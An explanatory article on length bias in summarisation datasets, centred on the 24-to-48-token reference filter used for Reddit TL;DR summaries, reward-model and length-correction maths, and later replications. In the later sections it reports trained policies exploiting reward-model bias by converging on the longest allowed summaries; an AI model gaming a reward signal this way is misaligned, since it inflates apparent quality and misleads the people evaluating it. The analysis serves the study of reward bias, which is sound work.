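# Length bias in summarisation datasets: what length filters control and what they miss

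## Why the length of a summary is hard to separate from its quality

Length bias is the tendency of a judge, human or automated, to rate a longer text above a shorter one because it is longer. It matters in automatic summarisation because researchers train and test summarisers on judgements of which summary is better, and judges tend to prefer the longer one. One common precaution is a length filter, a rule that discards every example whose summary length in tokens falls outside a fixed range. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.) The filter's effect on the bias depends on why judges prefer longer summaries, and there are at least three different possible reasons.

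### Coverage against concision

A summary has to be shorter than its source and still carry what matters in it. Two measures describe the tension: the compression ratio, which is the length of the summary divided by the length of the text it summarises, and coverage, which is how much of the important information in the text the summary contains. Lin (2009), in *Summarization*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that cutting harder often costs coverage. Here is an invented post of eighty words, of the kind that people put on the forum site Reddit:

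> My landlord has told me he is selling the flat and wants me out by the end of June. My lease runs until October. He has offered me one month's rent if I go early, but I start a new job in June and everywhere nearby costs about £300 a month more. My flatmate has already agreed to leave. I'd rather stay until October. Can he make me go, and if I do go, how much should I ask for?

And three summaries of it:

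| Summary | Text | Words | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | Landlord wants me out before my lease ends. Can he do that? | 12 | 0.15 |
| Informative | Landlord is selling and wants me out in June; my lease runs to October. He offers one month's rent. Must I go, and what should I ask for? | 28 | 0.35 |
| Padded | So I have a bit of a situation with my landlord, who wants me out before my lease ends, and I was wondering whether he can do that. | 28 | 0.35 |

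The padded summary is as long as the informative one but contains only the facts in the terse one. Even the informative summary leaves out the extra £300 a month, which anyone advising on a fair sum would want to know, so a longer summary could be better still.

How long a summary should be depends on the reader. A terse summary suits someone scanning a list of posts to decide which to open, but not someone who means to answer a post without opening it. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, dismissed the idea of a general-purpose summary for this reason. She listed uses that call for different summaries, such as previewing a text, replacing it or refreshing the reader's memory of it, and wrote, "It is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for."

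In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the target length is implicitly part of the task, and that a shorter or a longer summary might be better depending on the desired trade-off. They worked with the TL;DR dataset, which pairs Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Their instructions to labellers (people paid to compare or rate summaries) listed six qualities in rough order of weight, with "essence" first and "concise" fifth, but gave no firm rule for trading one against another. A labeller who follows that list will lean towards the more informative summary. On a separate seven-point scale for coverage, a summary scores 4 if it lacks at least one important piece of information and 7 if it has them all. A terse summary that leaves out something important would get about a 4, and the scale does not deduct points for padding.

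Researchers can also ask labellers to account for length when comparing summaries. Labellers for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had to treat each summary's length as its budget. If summary A had 100 tokens and summary B had 200, they reported which was better given its length. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. This is consistent with people being able to set length aside when asked, but it doesn't by itself show that the instruction was the reason.

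Target length can change which system looks best. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018) re-examined a 2001 evaluation in which 14 systems each wrote summaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words and human assessors scored the content. The system that ranked first at 50 words ranked sixth at both 200 and 400, and the rank correlation between the 50-word and 400-word orderings was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same order. The length that scores best also depends on the measure. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), ratings by a language model peaked at 150 tokens, word overlap with the dataset's human-written reference summaries peaked at 100, and scores on an automatic check of factual consistency peaked at 50.

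There is no known general rule for how long a summary should be. *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021) calls finding the right length one of the most important open problems in the field, and *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) recommends that evaluators treat length as a separate aspect of quality.

### From comparisons to a score

Much of the work on length bias starts from preference pairs: two outputs for the same input, with a label that marks which one a judge preferred. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each output a number r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two such numbers:

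P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the informative summary scores 0.5 above the terse one, the odds in its favour are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

A reward model is a model that researchers train on preference pairs to supply r. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that returns a single number for a post and a summary, and trained it to make this loss small on average:

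loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.47 when the two scores differ by 0.5 in the right direction, and 0.97 when the same gap is in the wrong direction. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction of the label. Any feature of the text that helps separate them this way can gain weight, including features that no labeller had in mind.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to use. A policy, the language model that writes the summaries, produces one, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward in Stiennon and colleagues' set-up has a second term, the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from:

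R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y of post x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.05, the value for their final policies, a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model loses about 0.12 points. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. It has no term for length, so if the reward model gives half a point for extra words, a longer summary that has become ten times as likely still has a net gain of about 0.38 points.

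Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] and trains directly on the pairs. This makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model π₀.

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. The usual result is a win rate, the share of inputs on which the judge prefers one system's output to that of a fixed baseline system. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test for chat assistants, AlpacaEval, which compares answers to 805 instructions. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the AlpacaEval judge's preferences agree well with a set of 20,000 human annotations. This agreement doesn't rule out length bias, because the developers of AlpacaEval found similar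 biases in the human judgements, as Dubois and colleagues report.

### Three reasons why a longer summary might win

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. Suppose the same holds for the landlord post, and 62% of labellers choose the informative summary over the terse one.

The longer summary may deserve its higher rating because its twenty-eight words leave room for June, October and the landlord's offer, so the reader learns more. Length then lies on the path from content to quality, because facts take words to state, and a summariser limited to twelve words would have to drop some. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that people typically rate thorough summaries above brief, vague ones, and it leaves open whether human preference is independent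 of length.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on chat answers, with a late-2023 GPT-4 model as the judge. It split what the judge prefers into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and other qualities that do not depend on length. Answers prompted to be detailed beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. But answers that consisted of the same text pasted three times, or that were prompted to be long and full of broad and unrelated detail, had win rates below the 50% of ordinary answers, so extra length alone was not enough to win. The evidence that the judge rewards information is weaker, because the detailed answers were longer as well as richer. Pasting an answer three times is also very crude padding, and a judge that marks it down might still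 prefer answers with subtler padding, such as "I have a bit of a situation with my landlord".

Length and quality can also share a cause. One person might reread the landlord post, write the informative version and get the dates right, while another skims it and writes "Landlord says my lease ends in June. Can he do that?", which is short and wrong. Over many posts by these two, the longer summaries would be more accurate and get better ratings, but because of the careful reading rather than the extra words. The careful writer would still get the lease right in eleven words, the length of the wrong summary. In statistical terms, length is a confound here, because it varies with quality and its effect on judgements can be mistaken for the effect of quality.

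*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates data in which a hidden variable, "user engagement", drives both the quality of the content and the length of a response, while length has no effect of its own on preference. A standard reward model fitted to these data still gave weight to length, so making a response longer raised its score even if the content stayed the same. The causal structure was built into the simulation, so the result shows that a shared cause can produce a reward for length, but not how often it does so in real preference data.

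A judge may also prefer a summary simply because it is longer. A labeller in a hurry may mistake length for thoroughness and choose a padded summary over a terse one that contains the same facts. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reserves the term "length bias" for the equivalent in reward models, which favour longer responses because of spurious correlations in their training data. (A spurious feature helps predict the labels without itself making an output better.) A reward model can learn this bias even from labellers who don't prefer length itself. If long summaries won in the training data because of their content, length still helps predict the labels, so the model may learn to reward length even where the content is missing. Reward models can also penalise length. In tests on mathematical reasoning in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026),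 the baseline reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues found that length had a large effect on win rates in AlpacaEval. They compared a GPT-4 model, now several generations old, against its own ordinary answers, which had a win rate of 50% by definition. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A request for detail changes what an answer contains as well as how long it is, so some of the 64.3% may be deserved. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning something on the path between the system and the verdict, but elsewhere they call it a "confounder".

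All of these explanations predict that longer summaries will get higher ratings, so even a strong correlation between length and ratings cannot distinguish between them. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons doesn't help either. The informative summary is 16 words longer than the terse one. A formula that added 1/32 of a point per word, regardless of content, would put it exactly 0.5 ahead, and so would a formula that gave half a point for the dates and the offer. The two formulas therefore have the same loss on this pair. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in human ratings of news summaries. People favoured the systems that wrote more, and the ratings could not show whether length or a better choice of content was responsible.

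In a comparison from Stiennon and colleagues, a preference for coverage is hard to tell from a preference for length. The post is about anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary, at 26 words, mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly describes the writer as unsure whether to try dresses on. The other, at 14 words, is accurate but misses the gist. Four labellers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter. The researchers used this case to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. That is a sensible reading, but the four labellers could also have chosen the longer summary because they liked more text.

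Better-chosen comparisons could distinguish between these explanations. The terse and padded summaries contain the same facts, so a preference for the padded one suggests that readers favour length itself. Comparing the padded summary with the informative one tests the effect of different facts, since both are 28 words long. To check for a shared cause, one could ask the same careful writer for a short and a long version and see whether the short one keeps the advantage. Preference data don't reliably contain such pairs. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to send to their labellers. A length filter narrows the range of lengths but doesn't supply the missing pairs.

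## The 24-to-48-token filter on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained their first summarisers on Reddit posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. This length limit was one of several filters that cut a corpus of about 3 million posts to 123,169. Later researchers reused the filtered data, so the Reddit summaries they worked with were also 24 to 48 tokens long.

### From 3 million posts to 123,169

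Reddit users often add a sentence or two of summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". Völske and colleagues collected posts with such summaries and released them in 2017 as a corpus called Webis-TLDR-17. Slides from Webis (2019), the research group behind the corpus, give its size as 3 million pairs of post and summary, but the copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, has 3,848,330.

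The posters wrote these summaries for other Reddit users, so nobody controlled their length or quality, and the Webis slides describe them as noisy. Some of the noise comes from the extraction software. According to *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022), the original code looked for "tl" and "dr" with up to three characters in between, so "abruptly" followed by a word starting with "dr" could count as a TL;DR. The code could also extract a whole post as its own summary. A very long "summary" in this corpus may therefore be an extraction error, and a length filter also removes some of these errors.

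Stiennon and colleagues started by filtering the posts:

- They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates.
- They extracted the TL;DRs again with their own rules and kept only top-level posts, not comments.
- They kept only subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) that the general public could understand. The final training set covers 29 of them, and about two thirds of its posts are about relationships.
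- They dropped posts whose titles began with a variant of "Edit" or "Update", which usually make no sense without an earlier post, and posts on certain topics, such as suicide.
- They dropped posts of more than 512 tokens, because longer ones would not fit into the models' input.

This left 287,790 posts. The team used these for reinforcement learning, which needs posts but no reference summaries.

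Supervised training needs reference summaries because the model learns to reproduce them, so the team also removed summaries that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", summaries with too much profanity, and summaries of fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, about 43% of the 287,790, and the team held out roughly 5% of them for validation. The team gave only one total for all the summary filters, which doesn't show how many posts the length rule removed. The length rule probably accounts for most of the 164,621 removed posts, since profanity and updates are unlikely to affect more than half of all summaries.

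A year earlier, an overlapping OpenAI team had used the same corpus but restricted the length of the model's summaries instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) cut posts to 500 tokens and let the model write up to 75. Labellers saw only model summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, cut off at that break, so all the model summaries they compared were longer than the 48 tokens that the later project allowed. During reinforcement learning, a summary without such a break got a fixed score of −1.

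Labellers preferred the 2019 model's summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues describe no length filter on the references, so length could have contributed to this preference. They attribute it to the model having learned to copy. The model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and labellers who used copying as a quick check on accuracy would have favoured its summaries. The trained model also won 96% of the time against the same model before any training on the task. If the line-break rule applied to both models in that comparison, their summaries were of similar length, so length can't explain the win. Accuracy is a plausible explanation, since in a check of 30 posts the researchers judged 26 of the trained model's summaries accurate, against 6 of the untrained model's.

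### The reasons for the window

The main text of the 2020 paper gives one purpose for the window: "to minimize the potential effect of summary length on quality". On this view, length is a nuisance that labellers have less opportunity to reward if no summary is more than twice as long as another.

An appendix gives a different reason. The trained policies tended to write summaries near the upper limit, and the researchers wanted to estimate how these would compare with the references at equal length. That requires references of about the same length as the policies' summaries. If the references had 10 tokens and the policies' summaries had 45, any estimate at equal length would be an extrapolation. This is a good reason for a floor, but the overlap in length only makes it possible to correct for a length preference afterwards, not to reduce it.

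The appendix also reports that summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually of low quality. This would justify a floor of 16, but it doesn't explain why the filter also removed summaries of 16 to 23 tokens, or why it has a ceiling.

Removing very short summaries because they tend to be bad also fits awkwardly with the aim of limiting length's effect, since it uses length as evidence of quality. That can be sensible, because a hasty poster may write both briefly and badly. The filter improves the data when it removes a careless eight-word summary, but it also removes accurate summaries of that length, which only makes the lengths more uniform. The total of 123,169 doesn't show how often each of these happened.

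### A check by a model that favoured length

Stiennon and colleagues later used their reward model to check whether the filters had removed worse summaries. The model scored the removed summaries more than 0.5 nats lower on average than the retained ones. Nats measure log odds using the natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.5 means a predicted 62% chance that the retained summary would be preferred.

The check is partly circular, because this reward model tended to give higher scores to longer summaries. Suppose its score were just the natural logarithm of the summary's length. A 15-token summary would then score 0.69 below a 30-token one, which is more than the half point that the team took as a sign of lower quality. A length bias this strong could produce the reported gap even if the short summaries were good.

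Removed summaries longer than 48 tokens complicate this. On the same length-only measure, a removed 60-token summary would score 0.69 higher than a retained 30-token one. If many of the removed summaries were long, a preference for length would have raised their average, and the low average would be fairly good evidence that their content was worse. If most were short, the preference would have lowered the average. The paper gives only one average, which may also include summaries removed for profanity or for starting with "Edit".

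I expect the removed summaries were somewhat worse, given what the team saw below 16 tokens, but the half point doesn't measure how much worse.

Labeller ratings for each length band, such as 10 to 15, 16 to 23 and 49 to 60 tokens, would have been much better evidence.

### How much a window can do

A simple model shows what a window achieves. Take two summaries A and B of the same post that differ only in length, and let the odds of preferring A depend on the ratio of the lengths:

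odds(A preferred to B) = (length of A / length of B)^b

The exponent b measures how strongly the judge favours length. At b = 0 length has no effect, and at b = 1 a summary twice as long has odds of 2 to 1 in its favour. In the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to adding b × ln(length) to each summary's score. Stiennon and colleagues used the same form for their length correction, which included the logarithm of the length ratio as a feature.

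The table compares the most unequal pair the window allows with a pair from a much wider range. The values of b are illustrative.

| b | 48 against 24 tokens | 96 against 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 (59%) | 3.5 to 1 (78%) |
| 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | 12 to 1 (92%) |
| 2 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 144 to 1 (99%) |

At b = 1, the window caps the effect of length at 67%, compared with 92% for the wider range of 8 to 96 tokens. Most pairs are less extreme. If lengths were spread evenly between 24 and 48 tokens, the average gap in log length between two summaries would be 0.23, which gives odds of about 1.26 to 1, or 56%. If they were spread evenly across the wider range, the average gap would be 0.69, which gives odds of 2 to 1, about the same as for the most unequal pair inside the window.

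In one of the paper's examples, a post asks for tips about a first date at the beach. The reference summary has 21 words, and the summary by the larger model trained on human feedback has 28, the last seven of which are "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" At b = 1, length alone would give the longer summary odds of 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance, of being preferred. That advantage is modest, but training can exploit it if it recurs across many comparisons.

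The window narrows the range of lengths but does not change b. A labeller who favours a summary twice as long by 2 to 1 does so whether the lengths are 24 and 48 tokens or 48 and 96. A reward model can learn that preference from filtered comparisons and may apply it to summaries outside the window. If its score rises by 0.69 for each doubling, a policy that is free to write 96 tokens gains as much by going from 48 to 96 as from 24 to 48. Only a limit on the length of the policy's own output would prevent this.

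Narrowing the range also makes b harder to measure. If lengths are evenly spread, log length varies about a third as much between 24 and 48 tokens as between 8 and 96, so a researcher would need roughly ten times as many comparisons to estimate b with the same precision. The filter therefore reduces the effect of a length preference but also makes the preference easier to overlook.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) replicated the 2020 project with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and found that the win rate of their trained policies still rose with summary length. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, and they left open whether it preferred longer ones or whether longer summaries were closer to what people want.

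### Summaries and posts outside the filter

The 24-token floor applied to reference summaries, but the models could write shorter ones. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, with no minimum, although an appendix refers to a "24-48 token limit for our task". Huang and colleagues think the original code enforced the ceiling by always sampling 48 tokens, cutting the text at the first end-of-summary marker, and replacing the score with −1 if there was no marker. The original policy's summaries did always stay under 48 tokens, but no comparable rule kept them from being too short.

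This happened with a supervised model from the replication. The post was by someone who had fallen for a friend while living with a girlfriend of five years. The model summarised it in one sentence about having feelings for a friend and not knowing how to forget them, and left out the girlfriend. The sentence has about 21 tokens, so the filter would have removed it from the training data if a Reddit user had written it.

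The 2-to-1 cap therefore holds in only one direction. A 48-token model summary can be at most twice as long as a filtered reference, but a 48-token reference can be four times as long as a 12-token model summary. At b = 1, that gives the reference an 80% chance of being preferred on length alone. About 56% of the comparisons in the final reward model's training data were between two model-written summaries, which the filter affected only indirectly, through models that had learned to write from filtered references.

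Huang and colleagues also measured the summaries in the released comparisons and found some as long as 169 tokens, against a maximum of 53 for the reference summaries in the supervised data. The median was 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones, so typical summaries were well within the window and the very long ones were exceptions. (The maximum is 53 rather than 48 because the replication used a different tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Anyone who keeps the numbers 24 and 48 but changes the tokeniser is applying a slightly different filter.)

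The posts used for reinforcement learning did not pass through the summary filters. Of the 287,790 posts, 57% were missing from the supervised dataset, many of them presumably because the poster's own summary was too short or too long. The policy learned from references of 24 to 48 tokens but had to summarise all of these posts, including some that may need only ten tokens or as many as eighty. The human evaluations against reference summaries used the filtered validation set, so they don't show how well the policy did on posts that the posters had summarised at a very different length.

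Replications have not always kept this distinction. Huang and colleagues guessed that the original project had reused the supervised dataset for reinforcement learning, so they did the same. One million training episodes then covered the 116,722 posts about 8.6 times, whereas the original policy would have trained on each post in the larger set fewer than four times. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a replication with an open-source training library, used the same 116,722 posts for supervised training but drew its reinforcement learning posts from the 6,447 in the filtered validation set. In both replications, unlike in the 2020 project, the window therefore determined which posts were used to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

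Hugging Face's *Filtered TL;DR Dataset* is available in two versions that are easy to confuse. The larger has filters only on the posts, and the other has filters on both posts and summaries. A researcher who uses the larger version by mistake gets reference summaries of any length.

Other projects reused the human comparisons or the instructions. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the comparisons as its standard summarisation data and notes a small length bias in the preferred responses. *RLTHF* (2025) gave a language model the six criteria that the 2020 labellers used. The criteria include whether a summary is "short and to-the-point" but don't mention a number of tokens, so a judge given only the criteria isn't told that the task had a limit.

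OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, set maximum lengths for summaries but no minimum. The limit was 128 tokens for a summary of a passage from the book, 192 for a summary of those summaries, and 384 at every level above. Summaries rarely exceeded these limits, and the researchers cut off any that did before showing them to labellers, who judged each summary against its own length budget.

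### The same 48 tokens for a short post and a long one

The filter limits summary length without controlling for post length. A 48-token summary has a compression ratio of 48% for a 100-token post and 10% for a 480-token post. For a 24-token summary, the shortest the filter allows, the ratios are 24% and 5%. Summary length can therefore vary by at most a factor of two, but the compression ratio varies by a factor of almost ten across these two posts.

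A preference for longer summaries may mean different things depending on the length of the post. In a 100-token post, 24 tokens may be enough for everything important, and another 24 are likely to be detail or padding. In a 480-token post, the second 24 tokens could contain the fact the poster's question depends on. A labeller who chooses the longer summary may therefore be responding to length when the post is short and to coverage when it is long. If b were estimated separately for short and long posts, it might well be higher for the long ones, for good reasons, but a single b for the whole dataset averages over the two.

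A filter on the compression ratio would solve part of this problem but create others. A range of 10% to 20% would require 48 to 96 tokens for the 480-token post, which seems reasonable, but 10 to 20 for the 100-token post, which may be too few for a readable summary. The amount of important information also doesn't grow in proportion to length, since someone can take 480 tokens to describe one quarrel or 100 to list five debts.

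The researchers had the posts' lengths, so they could at least have reported results by compression ratio. They set a maximum length for posts but list no minimum, so a summary could in principle be longer than its post. *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* does include a rule that compares the two lengths. As written, the rule removes examples whose summary is no longer than the post, which would be nearly all of them, so it presumably worked the other way round.

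### Good short summaries

The window also excludes short summaries that cover the essentials, as the landlord post shows. Of its three summaries, the filter would remove the terse one, which has about 15 tokens. It would keep the informative one, at about 35 tokens, and the padded one, which has about 31 but contains no more facts than the terse one. A model trained on the remaining summaries would have both good and poor examples of how to use 30 tokens, but none of how to state the essentials in 15.

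The filter also comes close to discarding a real reference summary, which Huang and colleagues reprint. For the post about the girlfriend of five years, the poster listed the long relationship, the new love and the confession in a few clipped phrases, and ended with "would like it to disappear, though it doesn't". The summary has about 25 tokens, just above the floor. Without the last three words, it would have about 20 tokens and the filter would discard it, even though it would have lost almost no content.

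Other ways of cleaning the same corpus keep such summaries. The 2022 project on domain-specific summarisation removed only those of fewer than six words, which excludes fragments but keeps the terse landlord summary. A lower floor preserves concise examples but widens the range of lengths. At b = 1, a 48-word summary would have odds of 8 to 1 against a six-word one. Stiennon and colleagues chose a narrow range, which suited their plan to compare summaries at equal length but left their models with no human-written examples of good summaries shorter than 24 tokens.

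## The length preference that survived the filter

Labellers still preferred longer summaries inside the 24-to-48-token window, and the policies learned to write close to the upper limit. OpenAI said in its announcement of the project that the models had adapted to this preference and "converged to the longest allowable length". Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of their policies' success came from length and tested whether the reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did.

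### Win rates with and without the extra length

In the main evaluation, labellers compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the poster's own. Stiennon and colleagues report that their policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model about ten times as large won 43%. Their policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

Because the policies' summaries were longer than the references, the researchers estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. The 6.7B policy's win rate against the references fell from about 70% to 65%, so length accounted for about a quarter of its 20-point lead over an even split.

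Length explained more of the policy's lead over supervised learning, about a third at 6.7B. This is consistent with the policy's 5-point fall if the supervised model's summaries were shorter than the references. Suppose the 6.7B supervised model won 43% of the time, like the larger one. The policy's lead would then be 27 points, and length would explain about 9 of them. The policy's fall accounts for 5, so correcting for length would have to raise the supervised model's rate by the other 4, to about 47%.

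Separate ratings suggest that the policies had also improved in other ways. Labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the policies beat the supervised models on all four. Their lead was largest on coverage, where extra words help most. Their lead on accuracy is some evidence of improvement beyond length, because extra words don't make a summary more accurate and, if anything, add chances for error. However, a labeller who liked a long summary might have scored it generously on every scale. The 6.7B policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

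### How the correction works

Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up contributions to its log odds. Theirs predicted which of two summaries a labeller would prefer, from the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the length ratio:

log odds(A preferred to B) = q(A) − q(B) + b × ln(length of A / length of B)

Each policy has a quality score q, and b is the strength of the length preference, as in the simple model of the filter. The researchers fitted the regression to their human comparisons, then set the log length ratio to zero, the value for equal lengths. The remaining term, q(A) − q(B), gives the length-controlled preference.

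Suppose the policy's quality is 0.62 above that of the references, b is 1, and the policy's summaries are 25% longer. These values are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the published win rates.

| | Log odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap alone | 0.62 | 65% |
| Contribution of length, 1 × ln(1.25) | 0.22 | |
| Quality gap and length together | 0.84 | 70% |

Other values of b could produce the same fall. With b at 2, the policy's summaries would need to be only 12% longer, and with b at 0.5, about 58% longer. The two win rates therefore aren't enough to determine how strong the length preference was.

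The window allows a rough estimate of b, because no policy summary could be longer than 48 tokens. If reference lengths were spread evenly between 24 and 48 tokens, a policy that always wrote 48 would have an average log length ratio of 0.31. A fall from 70% to 65% would require a b of about 0.75, or more if the policy wrote shorter summaries. At 0.75, a summary twice as long has odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favour. If short references were more common than long ones, a lower b would be enough to produce that fall.

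#### One slope for every policy

The regression uses a single length coefficient, b, for all policies, so ten extra tokens have the same estimated effect whichever model wrote them. This is a strong assumption, because a policy trained on human feedback might use extra tokens to add facts, while a weaker model might ramble. For news articles, the researchers reported the relation separately for each model, and ratings rose by 0.14 to 1.28 points per 100 characters.

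A wrong slope would change the corrected figure. In the example, with a 70% win rate and a 25% difference in length, the win rate at equal length would be 60% rather than 65% if the true b for this policy were 2, and about 68% if it were 0.5. The policy would beat the references either way, but the share of its lead due to length would be very different.

#### What the correction removes

In the landlord example, length alone gives the informative summary a 70% chance of winning against the terse one at b = 1. Suppose labellers choose it 70% of the time, but only because it contains more facts. The correction would attribute the whole preference to length and lower the informative summary's win rate to 50%. The padded summary is just as long, so if labellers thought it no better than the terse one, the same correction would lower its win rate from 50% to 30%.

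The regression cannot separate extra words that contain facts from padding because it has no measure of coverage. Its coefficient b is an average over both. If the extra words usually contained facts, b would be large because the longer summaries were better, and setting the length ratio to zero would remove some real quality along with the bias.

Some of b may also reflect a shared cause of length and quality. If a policy misinterprets some posts and its summaries of those posts are both short and bad, its longer summaries will win more often even if labellers don't care about length. A policy that is better overall and also writes more does not by itself inflate b, because each policy has its own q.

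If the single slope is right, the two published figures give a range, from 65% if none of the advantage associated with length counts as quality to 70% if all of it does. Someone who wanted the policy to include more facts would put its true advantage near the upper end. The 65% figure is more useful for judging whether the policy had learned anything besides writing more.

### Other attempts to control for length

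Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, applied a similar correction to summaries of the same filtered Reddit posts. They trained one policy with RLHF and another with RLAIF, which uses a language model's preferences instead of people's. The RLHF policy's summaries averaged 161 characters, the RLAIF policy's 164 and the supervised model's 132.

| Comparison | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
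|---|---|---|
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against supervised | 71% | 59% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |

The correction removed 12 points, about half, from each policy's lead over the supervised model. If the formula with the log ratio applied, b would have to be about 2.8 to explain a fall from 73% to 61% with summaries only 22% longer. A summary twice as long would then have odds of nearly 7 to 1 in its favour, a far stronger preference than the 2020 results require.

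Part of this difference may come from the method. Lee and colleagues used the length ratio, not its logarithm. Suppose policy A writes 40 tokens and B writes 20 for one post, then A writes 20 and B writes 40 for the next. Their average lengths are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Setting the ratio to 1 then penalises A, although A didn't write more overall. This could explain why the correction took RLAIF from 50% to 47% against RLHF when their average lengths differed by only 3 characters, though the 3-point drop could also be chance. The 2020 version doesn't have this problem because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 cancel out.

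Lee and colleagues call their correction imperfect because it assumes the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference. They suggest adding a term to the training objective that would push all policies towards summaries of similar length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, where labellers allowed for length while judging, the researchers saw no need for a correction.

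Another option is to compare policies only where their summaries have similar lengths, which avoids assuming a single slope. Stiennon and colleagues plotted quality against summary length and found that the 6.7B policy beat the supervised model at every length. Huang and colleagues replicated this finding with GPT-3.5 as the judge, instructed to penalise unimportant details. They grouped the results of their 6.7B models by the ratio of summary length to reference length, and the policies trained with reinforcement learning beat the supervised ones at every ratio.

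In the replication, Huang and colleagues also tried reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their spread. It produced shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but at any given length the models with and without whitening did about equally well. Someone who saw only the overall win rates might have concluded that whitening lowered quality at a given length.

Grouping summaries by length doesn't separate facts from padding either. It does show that the policies had learned to do more than write longer summaries, because a policy that had learned only that would have lost its advantage within each group.

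### Edits that improve a summary by shortening it

The correction measures the length preference in human judgements, but policies train on the reward model's scores. To compare the two, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers then compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which, and the reward models scored both. The table gives the share of cases in which each judge preferred the edited version.

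| Edit | Humans | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The 6.7B reward model agreed closely with people on edits that lengthened the summary but fell 10 points short of them on edits that shortened it. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for humans, a gap of about 14 points. The researchers concluded that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries.

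This test is more informative than a simple correlation between length and score because it includes edits in which a person improved a summary by shortening it. A judge that favours length will reject some of these edits.

People also preferred the lengthening edits more often than the shortening ones, by 12 points. That may be a length preference, or the lengthening edits may have been better, since adding a missing fact can help a reader more than cutting a redundant phrase. The averages in the table imply that labellers, who were free to improve a summary as they liked, shortened it in only about 24% of edits and lengthened it about three times as often, presumably because they thought important information was missing.

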